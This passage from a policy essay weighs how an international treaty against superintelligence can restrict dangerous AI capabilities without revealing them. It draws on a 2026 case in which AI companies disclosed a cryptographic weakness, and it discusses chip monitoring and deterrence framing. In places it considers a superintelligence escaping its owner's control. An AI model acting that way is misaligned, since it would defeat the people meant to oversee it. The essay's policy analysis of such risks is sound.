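The next day, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027, Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities, if they used P-256, one of the curves Valsorda had suspected. Google had to name the curve so that certificate authorities would know which keys to replace. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, estimated that the change affects about 23% of the web's current certificates, and accepted that it supported Valsorda's reading. He noted that the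 announcement was stronger evidence because Google was imposing heavy costs on its own certificate business.

The name of the weak method stayed out of the news for less than a week. By 8 December, The New York Times had reported that the weakness was in a version of elliptic curve cryptography, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026).

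The partial silence also did harm. Soghoian complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the experts who could explain the problem were keeping quiet, and that panic is an expensive way to carry out a major upgrade. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026) that conflicting warnings unsettled financial markets for a week.

Anthropic and OpenAI were still right to announce something, because replacing cryptography takes a long time. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Every month of complete silence would have given them more to collect. The companies were also right to withhold their methods. Mathematicians have studied elliptic curves for decades, so a reader who learns which curve is suspect still has to find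 the attack. Hiding the algorithm's name protected much less, although an attacker with a strong AI model does benefit from knowing which algorithm to target.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the companies cited in their statement, supports careful disclosure but not slower research. Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) welcomes closer cooperation between AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers, particularly when defenders need time to respond. But she argues that people trust a code because experts have tried hard to break it and failed. She also thinks nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

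Goldwasser discloses a commercial interest in the subject, since she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Soghoian reaches a conclusion similar to hers. He cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already made AI companies halt their cryptography research, and argues that telling them to stop is unwise and won't work.

Her argument fits codes better than superintelligence. Attacking a code also tests it, and the defenders can replace a code that fails. Someone who builds a superintelligence to see whether it is dangerous may not get the chance to replace it if it is. But her point about containment applies to both. If other laboratories will soon make a discovery, k will rise whatever the drafters do, so they will gain little by staying silent.

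The two cases also differ in how long the information remains harmful. Once everyone has replaced the weak cryptography, its weakness will matter only for old stored messages. A treaty offers no such replacement for a forbidden AI capability, so any hint in its text could remain useful for as long as the ban is needed. The drafters of an AI treaty therefore have more reason to be careful than Anthropic and OpenAI did.

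### Drafting tools and how they fail

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals according to their intended purpose. This approach works less well for AI because the danger may have little to do with the owner's purpose. Chlorine becomes a weapon only when someone decides to use it as one, but people who fear superintelligence think it could escape control even if its owner only wanted to cure diseases. Purposes are also easy to invent and hard to check. The Convention requires the quantity of a chemical to fit its stated purpose, and an AI treaty could apply the same condition to computing power. A company that claims to be training a model to read X-rays would then have to explain why it needs as much computation as a leading chatbot.

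Controls on inputs are easier to check, but they do little about inputs people already have. MIRI's researchers argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. New chips will soon greatly outnumber today's, but a state that hid enough existing chips could still run a forbidden project. The researchers also doubt that owners would voluntarily hand over every chip, and expect China and the United States to suspect each other of hiding some.

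Even perfectly monitored chips create a risk, because a state could seize them and start training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accepts that risk to preserve the safe use of existing AI. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give the others plenty of time to intervene. But governments and companies would have to give up a great deal, and many would refuse to join.

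A treaty can put test questions, pass marks and the reasons for each restriction in a confidential annex, but the rule itself has to be public because developers and courts need to see it. The annex may leak, and some of the governments that receive it will be the capable actors other members worry about most.

The events of December show that a confidential annex can also fail because people who know a secret have to act on it, and outsiders can watch them. Whether or not Google knew the details of the discoveries, the public learned more from its new rule for Chrome than from the NSA's advisory. If inspectors suddenly began asking every laboratory about one unusual training method, researchers would soon work out what was in the annex. Inspectors could hide their interest by asking about many methods each time, though this would make inspections longer.

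Naming a broad family to hide one member works only if the rule treats every member alike. The NSA told operators to move away from all the older public-key methods, which could have concealed the weak one. But it tolerated some of them for a while, and Valsorda looked for the weakness among the rest. Drafters who want to hide one dangerous training method among ten would have to give all ten the same deadline, penalty and exceptions. This would burden everyone who uses the nine harmless methods, and they will ask for exemptions. If officials exempt all nine, they will reveal which method is dangerous.

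Hurst's doubts about Valsorda's reading suggest an easier form of concealment. Readers learn less from a restriction that matches one the authorities had already planned. An agency that already restricts a wide range of research can tighten its rules without drawing the attention that an agency's first restriction would draw.

States can delegate updates to a technical body so that the treaty's drafters don't have to predict future developments. AI would need much faster updates than the chemical schedules have had, but frequent rulings would reveal what worries the experts, as they could under MIRI's draft. The body could make its decisions harder to interpret by announcing them together on fixed dates, mixing routine changes with important ones. This would not work in emergencies, because an urgent restriction cannot wait for the next date, and readers would infer from its timing that it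 matters. Governments may also be unwilling to let officials change the rules without their consent, but giving every large state a veto would make updates slow.

A treaty could cover every system that developers complete after negotiations open, to discourage them from rushing to finish before the ban takes effect. Finance ministers sometimes apply a tax change from the day they announce it, so that nobody can rush through a sale to avoid it. To avoid punishing people for something that was legal when they did it, the treaty could require developers to declare and delete the system instead of sending them to prison. Their engineers would still remember what they had learned, so rushing would still bring some benefit.

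The larger difficulty is that a treaty, unlike a tax, can't be prepared in secret, because it needs years of public argument. The rush that *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* predicts could therefore begin long before any announcement. MIRI's researchers propose introducing their agreement in stages, starting with measures to build trust and transparency, because arms control has usually developed that way and governments are not ready for the full version. Introducing it in stages is politically realistic, but it would also give developers a long warning.

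Drafters can reduce that problem by temporarily limiting the largest training runs before they settle the harder definitions. A limit on computation reveals little, and it would slow the developers best placed to rush. But the states that host those developers have the most to give up, and they would have to agree early.

### Should a treaty describe superintelligence as suicide?

Some campaigners think the right description of superintelligence would remove most of the temptation to build it. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody is close to able to control such a system, so building one would kill the builder along with everyone else. It says leaders who understood this would have no reason to cheat on a treaty and would want to join it and help enforce it, out of fear for their own lives. The page describes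 AI development as "a race to suicide" rather than a race for military dominance.

The argument holds if the leaders believe it. People sometimes drop a project when they become convinced that it endangers everyone, as researchers did with the idea of making mirror bacteria. But those researchers had much less to gain than a government racing to build superintelligence.

Critics reply that some leaders will hear the warnings and notice only that the technology is powerful. President Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" after years of public warnings about extinction. Sam Altman took the danger seriously in 2015 and proposed a new AI laboratory anyway. The campaigners partly agree. Their page describes hypothetical leaders who expect a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, and they concede there that some state might be reckless enough to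 try.

A short calculation shows how much depends on that belief. Let p be the chance that building the system kills everyone, G the value a leader places on success, and L the loss the leader would suffer in a catastrophe. Building looks worthwhile when

(1 − p) × G > p × L

With p at 5%, this is true if the leader considers the catastrophe less than 19 times as bad as success would be good. Most people would refuse that bet, but a ruler who expected to lose power or a war might accept it. The ratio falls to 9 at 10% and to 1 at 50%. At 95%, success would have to be worth more than 19 times as much as survival, and if death is certain, no prize is large enough.

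The framing therefore works best on leaders who think disaster is nearly certain, and most experts are less sure than that. MIRI's researchers write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%. The researchers consider such a risk plainly unacceptable, but a leader who consulted ordinary experts would hear a figure much closer to the reckless leader's 5% than to certainty.

Campaigners also find it hard to describe a capability's danger without describing its appeal. When MIRI's researchers answer the worry that their agreement would help authoritarian governments, they point out that an AI that obeyed its makers could give them "unrivalled economic, military, or technological power". They need this argument to explain why an unregulated race could also end in tyranny. But an ambitious ruler who is confident of controlling such an AI will see the argument as a reason to build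 it.

On their page, the campaigners cite North Korea, which has never used its nuclear weapons, as evidence that even a state that breaks international law will avoid its own destruction. But North Korea did build the weapons, and its leaders could break the rules and gain an advantage that way because building nuclear weapons, unlike using them, is not suicidal. The campaigners believe that building superintelligence is itself suicidal, and North Korea's behavior doesn't show what a government would do in that situation.

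For leaders who remain unconvinced, the page relies on enforcement. It suggests that if the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all declared that they would treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives, even a leader who disagreed would probably not risk it. It accepts that members may use military force as a last resort. That threat could work on a small state, but it is much less credible against nuclear powers, which include some of the countries most able to build superintelligence. Enforcement also requires several of the most powerful governments to be convinced first.

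Drafters could make building a superintelligence less attractive by stating that nobody knows how to control one, since leaders gain nothing from a weapon they cannot control. That statement is also easier to defend than a claim that a superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. A treaty that predicted certain death would be harder for doubtful governments to sign, and people might stop believing it if someone built a system that met the legal definition and no disaster immediately followed.

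Tone matters too. Bostrom uses the term "evocation hazard" for the risk that a vivid description will stir reactions that the same facts in dry prose would not. A treaty can explain the risk to every state, including the builder's own, in a sentence or two of its preamble and keep the operative articles technical. It does not need to call superintelligence one of the most powerful inventions in history or describe what its owner could achieve.

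This wording will do least to deter developers who think they have solved the control problem. They may point to tests in which their systems behaved well. A preamble that stresses the lack of control could even encourage them, since they would believe that only they could benefit from the technology. To restrain them, the treaty would have to rely on inspections and limits on computing power, which work whether or not a developer accepts the warning.
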